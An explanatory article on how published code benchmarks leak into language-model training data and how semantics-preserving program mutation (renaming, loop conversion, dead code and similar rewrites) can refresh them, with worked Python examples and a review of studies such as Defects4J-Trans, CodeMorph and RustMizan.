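# Refreshing code benchmarks with semantics-preserving program mutation

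## How published code benchmarks end up in training data

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how well language models write, repair or understand programs, and they usually publish the tasks so that others can check the results. Developers train their models on huge collections of public text and code. When benchmark tasks or close equivalents get into that training data, the benchmark is contaminated. A model that scores highly may then have worked out the answers, or it may have recalled them from training, which researchers call memorisation.

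One proposed remedy is semantics-preserving mutation, in which a tool automatically rewrites each program, for instance by renaming its variables, without changing its behaviour on any input. Evaluators then test models on the rewritten version. How much this helps depends on how benchmark items reach training data and on what models retain from them.

### What a benchmark item contains

Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, break an item down into an instruction in ordinary language, a program, and a reference result, or ground truth, against which evaluators score the model's output. A small example, here with new names and its last two lines merged, comes from a set of 800 short Python functions that Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, put together. The instruction is to predict what the function returns:

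```
def trim(text):
    shorter = text.rstrip("a")
    return shorter.rstrip("e")

assert trim("xxxxaaee") == ??
```

Python's `rstrip` removes every consecutive copy of a given character from the end of a string. This string ends in "e", so the first call, which strips "a", changes nothing. The second call strips the two e's and leaves "xxxxaa", which is the ground truth. GPT-4, given the original wording in early 2024, answered "xxxx". Scoring needs no human judge, because the evaluator replaces the question marks with the model's answer and runs the line to check whether the assertion holds.

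The usual metric is Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on the first attempt. Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often draw several answers per task and average the results; Gu and colleagues drew ten from the GPT models and 100 from the others. Pass@1 records only whether an answer is right, so a model whose training data included the completed assertion would score as well as one that traced both calls.

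Other benchmarks fill the three parts differently. In HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI, the model receives a function's header and description and must write the body. In Defects4J, it receives faulty code from real Java projects and must repair it. In both cases the ground truth includes a working program, and tests determine whether the model's version is accepted.

### Routes into training data

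Public code repositories are the most direct way for benchmarks to enter training data. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the text of every HumanEval problem. They found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people copied the whole dataset into their own projects.

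Code from a benchmark built on real software can end up in training data without anyone copying the benchmark, because the code was public first. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, looked for the source projects of several benchmarks in The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code that several developers use for training. The Stack contained 80% of the projects behind Defects4J and, depending on the version, between 83% and 92% of those behind SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Lite came out in 2023, but some of its bug fixes date from 2017. Even GitBug-Java, which uses recent bugs to avoid this problem, had between 39% and 61% of its projects in the collection. A project's presence does not prove that the fixed version of a file is there too, since the fix may be newer than the snapshot.

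Nor do fixes stay where programmers first put them. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, point out that blogs, academic papers and other repositories often duplicate them along with their test cases, so a filter by date may let copies through. Evaluation itself can leak as well. Outsiders test a commercial model by sending it benchmark questions, the company may annotate a sample of its traffic for later training, and the questions go in with the rest. Matton and colleagues raise this possibility and report that one commercial system, given deliberately incomplete HumanEval prompts, returned the exact reference solution. (The incident shows that the system had the solution, though not which way it came in.)

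Synthetic data is harder to trace. Developers commonly have one model write exercises with solutions and then train another on them. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 model-written examples, and found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems, 12.8% of the benchmark. For example, HumanEval's `sum_to_n` adds the numbers from 1 to n in a single expression, and CodeAlpaca's `sum_all_nums` does the same with a loop.

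It's not obvious that anything leaked in a case like this, because there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, as Matton and colleagues note, and a large enough synthetic set may cover most of them by chance. The effect on scores looks much the same either way. When they added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set, to the training data for one of their models, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, while its score on a new, hand-written benchmark of the same format did not change.

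### Why filters miss edited copies

Developers try to keep test items out of training data. The standard method, n-gram filtering, treats a training text as contaminated if it shares a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) with a test item. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI set n to 13 for GPT-3 and used a threshold of 50 shared characters for GPT-4. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models for programming, set n to 10.

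The method is fast and catches verbatim copies. A few new names and a different kind of loop are enough to get a copy past it, because they break up every long run of matching tokens, as with the two summing functions above. Yang and colleagues measured this on 200 pairs of prompts, half true matches and half random. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed matches and false alarms. A ten-token filter scored 1 when the matches were exact copies of HumanEval problems and 0 when they were rephrased in Python.

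Missing those copies matters because models learn the answers from them. The same team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, an open model, on rephrased HumanEval problems, and its Pass@1 on the originals rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training on the originals raised it to 100%, so rewording reduced the gain, but a developer whose filter found no copies could still have published a badly inflated score. The result also suggests a problem for mutation, since training on the original problems may well help a model solve reworded ones.

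A looser filter can wrongly flag unrelated tasks as duplicates. Matton and colleagues give the example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb", which differ by one word but describe unrelated tasks. Matching by meaning works better. Yang and colleagues had a strong language model compare each test item with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and got an F1 of 0.995 on rephrased Python. This method requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

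### Benchmarks that are clean for now

Even a benchmark that no current model has seen can lose its value later, when developers train new models on it. This is called future memorisation. Collecting the tasks carefully cannot prevent it, so someone has to keep supplying versions that models have not been trained on.

*RustMizan* (2026) is a benchmark of 42 real security flaws in Rust programs. Its creators found no evidence of contamination in the overall scores of four leading models, although one model cited the public catalogue numbers of particular flaws from memory. They still ask researchers to mutate the programs before testing, because they expect later models to have trained on the published versions. Matton and colleagues released a new benchmark while conceding that it would probably leak into training data, as HumanEval had. They judged an open benchmark more valuable than one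 available only through a company's interface.

Signs of leakage can increase from one model version to the next. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two successive Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent tasks at the command line and grades the outcome with hidden tests. They counted the tasks on which a model, while working, stated a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Kimi K3 did so on one of 63 tasks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so on nine. An automatic judge made the count from a single attempt per task, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

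### Familiarity as a clue

Developers rarely publish their training data, which leaves outsiders to infer exposure from how a model behaves. One common measure is negative log-likelihood. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For the token that actually comes next, the measure is

NLL(xᵢ) = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and averaging over all tokens gives a figure for the whole text. A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1, and one it expected with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. A low average therefore means that the text is familiar to the model.

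Ramos and colleagues computed the average negative log-likelihood per token for the repaired files in several bug benchmarks. For codegen-multi, a code model from 2022, the Defects4J files averaged 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% per token. Its average on Java projects from 2024 was 5.6 times as high, which corresponds to roughly 43% per token. When given the opening lines of one Defects4J solution, codegen-multi reproduced the next lines word for word, including the comments. Llama 3.1, which was trained on far more data, showed only a small difference between old and new benchmarks.

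Low values do not prove that a model trained on an item, as De Koning and colleagues also stress. Code is repetitive, and a model can predict much of a file it has never seen. In the same study by Ramos and colleagues, models correctly produced nearly half of the five-token runs they were tested on in the new projects. Those projects may also differ in kind from the famous ones that benchmarks draw on, which would raise their values for reasons unrelated to leakage. In bug-fix benchmarks, most lines of a repaired file were there before the repair, so the file would have low values for a model that had trained on an older version but never seen the fix.

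The measure's values are also comparable only within a family of models that split text into tokens in the same way, and most commercial models do not reveal the probabilities. Some researchers therefore combine several signals. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Keung and Yu, 2026) proposes a detector for leaked code benchmarks that also considers whether the code a model generates resembles the reference and whether it works.

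### What models can recite

Verbatim reproduction is much stronger evidence. Qin and colleagues gave four base models (those with only their initial training on raw text) a few solved problems and one unsolved problem, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. They counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if a model then produced its complete description and reference solution, neither of which appeared in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the benchmark, including the misspelling "examble" in one description. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base did so for 73.8%, and models from DeepSeek and Tencent for only 9.1% and 6.7%.

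Contamination thus varies greatly between models of the same year. Low figures do not establish that the problems were absent from training, since a model can fail to recite a problem it was trained on. ERNIE's figure was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, an edition of the same benchmark with better tests. The strict matching rule, which rejects an answer if even one variable is renamed, seems a more likely reason than the problems being absent from ERNIE's training data.

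The most consequential case so far is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from well-known Python projects that became a standard benchmark for coding agents. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

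Faulty tests were part of the reason. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One test imports a function by a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. Such tests increase the advantage of contamination, because a model trained on the original repair can reproduce the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, from the web framework Django, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the report did not specify, along with the Django version that introduced it.

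OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so the extent of the problem is unknown. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

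In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues measured how often models recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. A model first saw the task's identifier and a few pieces, with no access to the project's files, the repair or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its output with the hidden material and noted anything specific to the task that the prompt had not yet contained. They graded the results as no recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the repair's logic, or recall of the actual patch or tests. For every model they tested, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed recall of the actual patch or tests.

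The 18% is better evidence of recall than the larger number, which appears to include tasks where a model named only the right file. The identifier gives away the project, so a model that knows Django well could sometimes guess the file from a broad description. Even a patch can be guessed when the repair is a single line and the model already has most of the report. Chen and colleagues applied the procedure only to SWE-bench Verified. Running it on bugs reported after the models' training would have shown how often a good guess passes for recall. Still, 18% of this benchmark is 90 tasks, and guessing seems unlikely to account for most of them.

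## How a program is rewritten without changing what it does

Guan and colleagues give a formal condition for a mutation to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Write ⟦p⟧ₓ for the result of running program p on input x. A mutation M preserves the behaviour of p if

⟦p⟧ₓ = ⟦M(p)⟧ₓ for every input x.

The rewritten program must do the same thing as the original on every input the original accepts, including inputs no one has tried. The original's correct answers then still apply, so evaluators get new programs without having to work out new answers. Guan and colleagues also require the text to change more than trivially, since a model trained on the original would otherwise see nearly the same text again.

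The formula doesn't specify what counts as the "result". For a function that only computes a value, the returned value is enough. Other programs also print text, write files or stop with an error. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 operators that 28 publications present as preserving behaviour. Operators from five of those publications insert print statements, which change the printed output but not the return value. The result can't include running time, because hardly any rewrite would then qualify.

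Readers may also confuse the name with mutation testing, an older technique in which engineers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. *SCRBench* (2026) contains both kinds of edit. Some preserve behaviour by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. Others are meant to break the program by replacing one arithmetic, logical or comparison operator with another, such as `<` with `<=`.

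### From text to syntax tree

Mutation tools first parse a program, converting its text into a syntax tree, because plain search-and-replace can break code. Replacing every `i` with `k` to rename a variable, for example, would also turn `if` into `kf`. Each node of the tree stands for one construct, such as a loop, a comparison or a name, and its branches lead to the parts of that construct. The line `count += 1` becomes an assignment node with branches for the name `count` and the constant 1. A mutation operator finds nodes of a certain kind, replaces them with equivalent ones, and converts the tree back to text.

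Renaming requires more than the syntax tree, because two functions in the same file may each have a variable called `i`. The tool must determine which occurrences refer to the same variable. In a project with many files, it also has to follow a name into every file that imports it.

### One function, step by step

The function below counts the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to 10. For the list [4, 6, 5, 5] it returns 2, because 4 + 6 and 5 + 5 both qualify.

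```
def pairs(nums):
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i):
            if nums[i] + nums[j] == 10:
                count += 1
    return count
```

Renaming is by far the most common operator. Of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 25 rename variables. Guan and colleagues replace variable names with either numbered names such as `var1` or random strings such as `QxL`. Both kinds of replacement remove the hints that a name like `count` gives about what the code is for.

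Loop conversion comes next. A `for` loop in Python steps through a sequence on its own, while a `while` loop repeats as long as a condition holds. To turn the first into the second, the tool has to set a counter before the loop and increase it at the end of each pass. After renaming all four variables and converting the inner loop, the function looks like this:

```
def pairs(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in range(len(var1)):
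        var4 = 0
        while var4 < var3:
            if var1[var3] + var1[var4] == 10:
                var2 += 1
            var4 += 1
    return var2
```

Constant unfolding replaces a number with an arithmetic expression of equal value, so 10 might become `17 - 7`. Compilers routinely do the reverse to make programs run faster.

Several operators work on conditions. Flipping negates a condition and swaps the code for the true and false cases. Nesting splits a combined test, so that `if a and b` becomes an `if b` inside an `if a`. If there is an `else`, the tool has to copy it to both levels. A tool can also use `and` to add a test that is always true, such as `8 > 6`, to a condition.

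The remaining families add or move code. Dead code either never runs or computes a result that the program never uses. Reordering swaps neighbouring definitions, which is safe if neither depends on the other. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 operators for scientific programs, most of which insert dead code and comments or remove what an earlier step inserted.

With the constant unfolded, the condition flipped, an always-true test attached and an unused variable added, the function reads:

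```
def pairs(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in range(len(var1)):
        var5 = var3 * 2
        var4 = 0
        while var4 < var3:
            if not (var1[var3] + var1[var4] == 17 - 7) and 8 > 6:
                pass
            else:
                var2 += 1
            var4 += 1
    return var2
```

A reordering step could now swap the lines that define `var5` and `var4`. On the list [4, 6, 5, 5], `var3` takes the values 0 to 3. When `var3` is 0, the inner loop does not run. At 1, the sum is 6 + 4 = 10, so the negated condition is false and the `else` part raises `var2` to 1. At 2, the sums are 9 and 11, and `pass` does nothing. At 3, the sums are 9, 11 and 10, and the `else` part raises `var2` to 2, the same answer as before.

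Most operators work on only some programs, and some operators change the text more than others. Guan and colleagues counted how many of the 800 functions in CRUXEval, the output-prediction benchmark, each operator could change. They also used BLEU to measure how similar the variants were to the originals. BLEU scores texts on their overlapping runs of tokens, and identical texts score 100.

| Operator | Functions it can change, of 800 | BLEU similarity to the original |
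|---|---|---|
| Renaming with numbered names | 785 | 43 |
| Constant unfolding | 455 | 70 |
| Always-true condition | 374 | 56 |
| Loop conversion | 306 | 44 |

Loop conversion alone would leave 494 of the 800 functions as published, so tools combine operators. The order can matter because one rewrite may make another possible. For instance, splitting a combined condition can produce a chain of `elif` branches that a different operator can then break up.

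### Counting the variants

Even a function this short has a great many variants. Suppose that each of its two loops can take two forms and each of its three constants five, and that each of its four variables takes a name from its own list of ten. The number of different texts is

2² × 5³ × 10⁴ = 4 × 125 × 10,000 = 5,000,000.

A tool picks one of the possible rewrites at random. If it records the seed, the number that determines its random choices, anyone with the same tool can reproduce the variant.

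The total overstates the variety, since the names alone contribute a factor of 10,000. A reader who ignored names and how constants are written would see only four different functions.

*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that new kinds of rewrite add more than new versions of old ones. The researchers searched for the sequence of rewrites that would most fool clone detectors, which are models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. For one detector, CodeBERT, where a distance of 0 meant "same" and 1 meant "different", the search reached an average distance of 0.51 with one version each of four common operators. Five versions of each raised it only to 0.53, while 20 operators of new kinds raised it to 0.95. Clone detectors are much simpler than the models that benchmarks are meant to test, so the exact distances may not carry over.

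### Where rewrites go wrong

Loop conversion looks harmless, and Guan and colleagues call the equivalence guaranteed because the two kinds of loop are interchangeable. That holds only if the tool handles the details correctly. The loop on the left of this pair (shown first) adds up the numbers in a list and skips the negative ones:

```
for i in range(len(nums)):
    if nums[i] < 0:
        continue
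    total += nums[i]
```

```
i = 0
while i < len(nums):
    if nums[i] < 0:
        continue
    total += nums[i]
    i += 1
```

The command `continue` skips the rest of the current pass and starts the next one. In the `for` loop, Python moves on to the next number automatically. In the `while` loop, `continue` also skips the line that increases `i`, so the program checks the same negative number again and never stops.

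*RustMizan*, the benchmark of security flaws in Rust programs, has a safer version of this operator. The converted loop fetches the next item in its condition, before the body starts, so a `continue` in the body cannot skip the fetch.

The loop variable can also end with a different value. If `nums` has four elements, the `for` loop leaves `i` at 3 and the `while` loop leaves it at 4, which matters if a later line uses `i`. If the list is empty, the `for` loop never defines `i`. The two loops also differ if their body changes the length of the list, because `range(len(nums))` computes the length once and the `while` condition computes it again on every pass.

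Renaming fails when a program looks up a name stored as a string. Programmers call this kind of lookup reflection. For example, Python's `getattr(account, "balance")` looks up the attribute `balance`. If a tool renames the attribute but not the string, the program still parses but crashes when it runs. Many programs that save data to files depend on reflection because they use field names as labels in the file.

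Rewriting a condition can change what a program does because programmers can define what `==` means. In Python, `a == b` normally runs a method that belongs to `a`, so swapping the two sides may run different code and give a different answer. Replacing `not (a == b)` with `a != b` carries a similar risk, since a class can define `==` and `!=` separately. The flipped condition in the worked example therefore keeps the original comparison and puts `not` in front of it.

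Moving code into a new function can also change when the program evaluates it. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor. The original program read the first element of an array only if a condition was true. The editor moved the whole test into a new method and passed the element to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a method, so the new program tried to read from an empty array and crashed. The editor's developers did not understand the first report of the bug.

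Such errors are common in published research tools. Hort and colleagues took 39 operators for C and C++ from the code that four publications had released, applied them to real functions, and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 changed what the code did. The other 16 may also be faulty, because an operator that fails one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing 20 checks in a row.

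### Checking equivalence

No program can correctly decide, for every original and variant, whether the two are equivalent. As Hooda and colleagues note, this follows from a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Given any program r, we can write two others. Program A returns 0 immediately, and program B runs r, ignores its output, and then returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when r eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

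The theorem rules out a checker that works for every pair of programs, but a particular rule can still be proved safe. Renaming a local variable preserves behaviour if the new name is not already in use and no code looks up the old name as a string. A tool that applies the rule only when those conditions hold produces equivalent programs by construction.

*RustMizan* takes this approach with tools that Rust programmers already use. Rustfmt, the official formatter, changes the layout. The syn library parses the code into a syntax tree, and the quote library turns the edited tree back into code. Rust-analyzer, which supplies code editors with information about Rust programs, handles renaming and updates every reference in the project. The mutation tool changes only clear-cut cases and restores the previous version if any step fails. Its developers say that this makes checks by people or models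 unnecessary, but they also applied every operator to well-tested open-source packages and confirmed that the packages' tests still passed.

A rewrite preserves behavior by construction only if its rules and the code that implements them are correct. Gheyi and colleagues gathered 226 reported bugs in the automatic rewriting functions of IntelliJ IDEA, Eclipse and NetBeans, which are all mature and widely used. In 185 cases the new program no longer compiled, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. Compiling every variant is therefore worthwhile, but it would catch only the first kind of bug. The sample includes only reported bugs, so it doesn't measure how often these functions fail overall.

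Running tests is the most common substitute for proving that a rewrite preserves behavior. Hooda and colleagues relied on tests to build Auto-SPT. They had a language model write up to 20 candidate programs for each operator, then used unit tests to select the best one. That program can rewrite any number of others without calling the model again, so it takes little compute and behaves the same way every time. In a trial on 1,000 Python programs, the best renaming program changed 760 without failing a test, while an earlier hand-written tool managed 989. When converting loops, Auto-SPT managed 706 and the hand-written tool 621.

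Tests cover only the inputs their writers included. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, ran original and rewritten programs on the same thousands of automatically generated inputs. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites by six models, including GPT-4o, behaved differently from the originals, and the existing tests missed about 21% of these faulty rewrites. If that share held for every model, roughly 4% to 7% of all rewrites would be wrong and still pass. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the tests would be no better at catching those that remain.

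Ludwig and colleagues give an example of an error that tests missed. A model translating a simulation of nerve cells from one programming framework to another dropped a line that counts down the time before a cell can fire again. The translation passed all three of the developers' test inputs, with up to 500,000 simulated cells, but failed on a generated input with only 1,280. Yet their own mutation tool accepts any variant that compiles and passes the developers' tests, the kind of check they show to be unreliable. This is less of a problem than it would be for deeper rewrites, because most of the tool's operators add only comments or dead code.

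For some benchmarks, it matters little whether the variant matches the original on every input. A CRUXEval item involves only one input, so the evaluator can run the variant on it and compare the result with the ground truth. If they agree, the item is correctly labelled, even if the variant and the original would differ on other inputs. Equivalence on all inputs becomes essential when the model has to repair, translate or analyse the whole program.

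### Letting a language model do the rewriting

Unlike *RustMizan*, *CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to apply the operators. Rao and colleagues argue that a fixed tool can only change the patterns its programmers foresaw, while a model adapts each rewrite to the code and works in many languages. Their system, CodeMorph, has 26 operators, including the familiar ones and some that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as moving a condition into its own function.

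CodeMorph first has a GPT-4 model rename the function and its variables. In each later round, it selects an operator and the model uses it to rewrite the program. The new version must compile (or, in Python, pass a syntax check), and at least two of three other models must judge it equivalent. CodeMorph then compares it with the original, using the number of edited characters and a plagiarism detector. It discards the rewrite if the similarity has gone up, and favours the types of operator that have lowered it most. The process stops after 15 rounds or when the similarity score reaches 0.2. Each rewrite costs about $0.20.

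To test the effect on programs that a model had certainly seen, Rao and colleagues used StarCoder, whose training data is public, and took 20 files from that data in each of five languages. They removed one, three or five lines from each file, asked StarCoder to fill the gap, and judged the answers by hand. On average, accuracy was 24.67 percentage points lower on the rewritten files than on the originals. The largest drop was for single lines of Python, where StarCoder correctly completed 16 of the 20 original files and 7 of the 20 rewritten ones.

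Single rewrites made hardly any difference to StarCoder's accuracy. When Rao and colleagues applied each of the 26 operators separately to one Python file and one Go file, the model still got 94.3% of the completions right. This suggests that a refresh needs several operators per program, although two files are very little evidence.

The main experiment included no files from outside the training data, so it cannot distinguish the effect of removing memorised text from the effect of making the code more convoluted. Some rewrites made the task easier. When the rewriting model moved a complicated condition into its own function, StarCoder only had to supply the function's name.

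The checks also let errors through. Human reviewers found that four of the 20 Java variants no longer matched their originals, along with up to three in each of the other languages, even though all of these had passed the compiler and the vote. A few of the operators may themselves change what a program does. One adds error-handling code, and the variant behaves differently on any input where that code suppresses an error the original would have raised.

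Stronger models are better at spotting faulty rewrites. Gheyi and colleagues showed their 226 faulty rewrites to several models that had no special training for the task. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, recognised 80.5%. Since every rewrite was faulty, these figures don't measure how often a model would reject a sound one. The programs were also tiny, averaging about 11 lines, and a compiler would have caught most of the bugs.

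Fixed rules seem better for a benchmark that people will refresh many times. An error in a rule affects every program in the same way, so developers can find and correct it once, while a model may make a new mistake in each round. Auto-SPT has some of the advantages of both, because a model writes its rules and is not used after that. CodeMorph's greater variety may still be worth the extra work for a small benchmark whose owners can read every variant, as Rao and colleagues did.

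### Keeping the labels correct

A variant that behaves exactly like the original program can still have the wrong label. *RustMizan* asks models which functions and lines contain the flaw, so its ground truth includes function signatures and line numbers. If an operator inserts a ten-line helper function above a flaw on line 4, the flaw moves to line 14, and a model that correctly reports line 14 would get no credit under the old label. Renaming a function likewise invalidates labels that refer to it by name.

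The benchmark's mutation tool tracks vulnerable lines differently for each type of operator. For layout changes and insertions, it places a comment with a unique code directly above each vulnerable line, and the comment moves with the line. Afterwards, the tool finds the comments, records the vulnerable lines' new numbers, and deletes the comments.

This marker tracking does not work for operators that edit the syntax tree, because syn discards comments when it parses the code. For these operators, the tool records the exact text of each vulnerable line and searches for it in the new version. If that text appears more than once in a file, the tool can't identify which occurrence is vulnerable, so it leaves that file unchanged and rewrites only the other files. This happened in 29 of the benchmark's 173 programs.

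Renaming changes the text of the line itself, so the tool keeps a map from old names to new ones, uses it to update the labels, and confirms that a line still exists in the expected place.

Content matching works only if the rewrite leaves the text of the vulnerable line intact. The structural operators can therefore change everything around the flaw but not the flaw itself, which is the part of the program that a model is most likely to have seen in security advisories and patches. Only renaming and layout changes affect that line. The tool logs which operators it applied to each program, so researchers can at least see which programs it changed little.

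Repair benchmarks use tests to check whether a repair is correct. If a tool renames a function that the tests call, it must also update the name in the tests, or every correct repair will fail.

### Tasks that suit the method

Mutation can only change the model's input, so it suits tasks that supply a program as input, such as predicting the program's output, translating it into another language, completing it, or finding and repairing a fault.

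Rewriting the program does little for a benchmark like HumanEval, which states its tasks in prose. The program in such an item is the reference solution, which the model never sees, so rewriting it changes neither the question nor the tests that decide the score. Renaming the function and its parameters in the header would not stop a model that had memorised the answer to "add the numbers from 1 to n" from recognising the request. To refresh an item like this, someone has to reword the description or change the task.

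Benchmarks built on whole repositories, such as SWE-bench Verified, supply both prose and code. Chen and colleagues rewrite the bug report and, in a separate step, replace the repository's internal names using a reversible mapping.

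## The case for rewriting a benchmark that models may have seen

People who favour mutating a contaminated benchmark argue that building a good new one takes a lot of work. To collect real security flaws in Java programs for *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) began with 933 known flaws in 400 GitHub projects and found the developers' repairs for 698. After they dropped repairs that involved other languages or had no tests, 199 remained. They reproduced 42 new flaws, but only 15 had a repair confined to one place in the code, which the repair tools in their comparison required. The 42 flaws in *RustMizan* took similar effort, since two reviewers annotated each one independently and then settled their differences. Wu and colleagues add that new collections may not help if developers have already trained their models on all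 public code.

Mutation avoids most of this work, because a tool with sound rules can rewrite a whole benchmark without anyone collecting or labelling new items. Guan and colleagues leave an item's instruction and reference result alone and replace its program p with

p′ = M₁(M₂(…Mₘ(p))),

where each M is a mutation. If every step preserves behaviour, so does the chain. With two steps, for any input x,

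⟦M₁(M₂(p))⟧ₓ = ⟦M₂(p)⟧ₓ = ⟦p⟧ₓ,

so evaluators can combine operators freely and get many new tests from one set of answers.

The argument also depends on the premise that if a model works out what a program does, it should reach the same answer regardless of variable names or the kind of loop used. A model that recalls a published item may get the altered version wrong. On this argument, if a score falls after a refresh, part of the original score came from something other than understanding the code.

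Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a CRUXEval function that takes three lists, empties the second, appends it to the third and returns the first. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted the output correctly when the parameter was called `lists`, but wrongly answered with a single integer when it was renamed `var1`. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, got both versions right, so only the renamed version distinguished the two models. The example doesn't show that GPT-4o mini had memorised anything, though, because the word `lists` is a useful hint even to a reader who has never seen the function.

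### Two early rewritten benchmarks

Wu and colleagues used mutation because Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub, might have seen the repairs for the flaws in their study. All the flaws came from public GitHub projects, and OpenAI had not released the training data. Wu's team took 50 flaws, 15 of their own and 35 from an older collection called Vul4J, and made three variants of each: one with new names, one with a new structure and one with both. They called the resulting 150 programs VJBench-trans.

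The researchers did much of the rewriting by hand. A tool suggested synonyms for the names, but they corrected these to fit the code and changed the structure themselves. They ran the original tests to confirm that the flaws were still there, and found no match for the rewritten functions when they searched GitHub and Google.

Codex repaired an average of 10.2 of the 50 originals over 25 runs. It repaired 8.1 after renaming, 10.0 after structural changes and 8.7 after both. The drop was larger for a fine-tuned version of InCoder, a smaller open model, which had been trained on bug repairs and went from nine repairs to four after both changes. Wu and colleagues took the small drop for Codex as evidence that it could repair flaws it had not seen. Most later work has instead used mutation to question high scores.

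Some variants were easier than the originals. Fixing one flaw in Vul4J required calling `trim()`, which removes spaces from the ends of a string, on an expression inside a long condition. None of the 13 models and repair tools fixed the original, but all four fine-tuned models fixed the variant, in which the structural rewrite had moved the expression into its own statement.

Defects4J-Trans applied the idea to ordinary bugs and automated most of the work. In *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 438 single-function bugs from Defects4J. (A later paper counts 483.) Their tool renamed variables, converted loops, replaced `switch` statements with `if` statements, inserted up to three pieces of dead code per function and negated conditions twice. A small language model chose new names meant to look natural. The team then inspected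 the variants and ran the benchmark's tests on them.

Eleven open models, with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, had 200 attempts at each bug. On average they correctly repaired 78.3 of the original bugs and 39.6 of the variants, a fall of 49%. StarChat2 fell the most, from 92 repairs to 30. In two model families, the 33-billion-parameter version lost a larger share of its repairs than the 6.7-billion one, and Li and colleagues suspect that the larger models had overfitted to the original dataset. But the largest model in the study, Speechless-CodeLlama, lost the smallest share, falling from 107 repairs to 66.

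The models' patches suggest that lost recall was not the only problem. Many edited the inserted dead code or the doubled negations and left the fault alone. When Li and colleagues also gave four of the models the original bug reports, the average number of correct repairs on the variants rose from 32 to 68. They attribute the increase to the quality of the reports. But the reports were also public text that nobody had rewritten, so they may have helped some models recall the published fix.

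Other researchers have since used the dataset to check their own repair systems, including in *DynaFix* (2025) and *CausalRepair* (2026). *CausalRepair* justifies the choice by noting that Defects4J-Trans came out in October 2024, after the training data for DeepSeek V3 ends. Models with later training data may have seen the variants as well as the originals, as with any published benchmark, so this reasoning doesn't extend to them.

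### Generating variants on demand

In a paper that first appeared in March 2025 and later at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Guan and colleagues proposed a framework that generates variants of an existing benchmark whenever evaluators need them. Each variant must be equivalent to the original and also show "syntactic divergence", meaning that its text differs enough that it can still test a model trained on the original. They set no numerical threshold for divergence, so only an experiment can show whether a given mutation operator produces enough of it.

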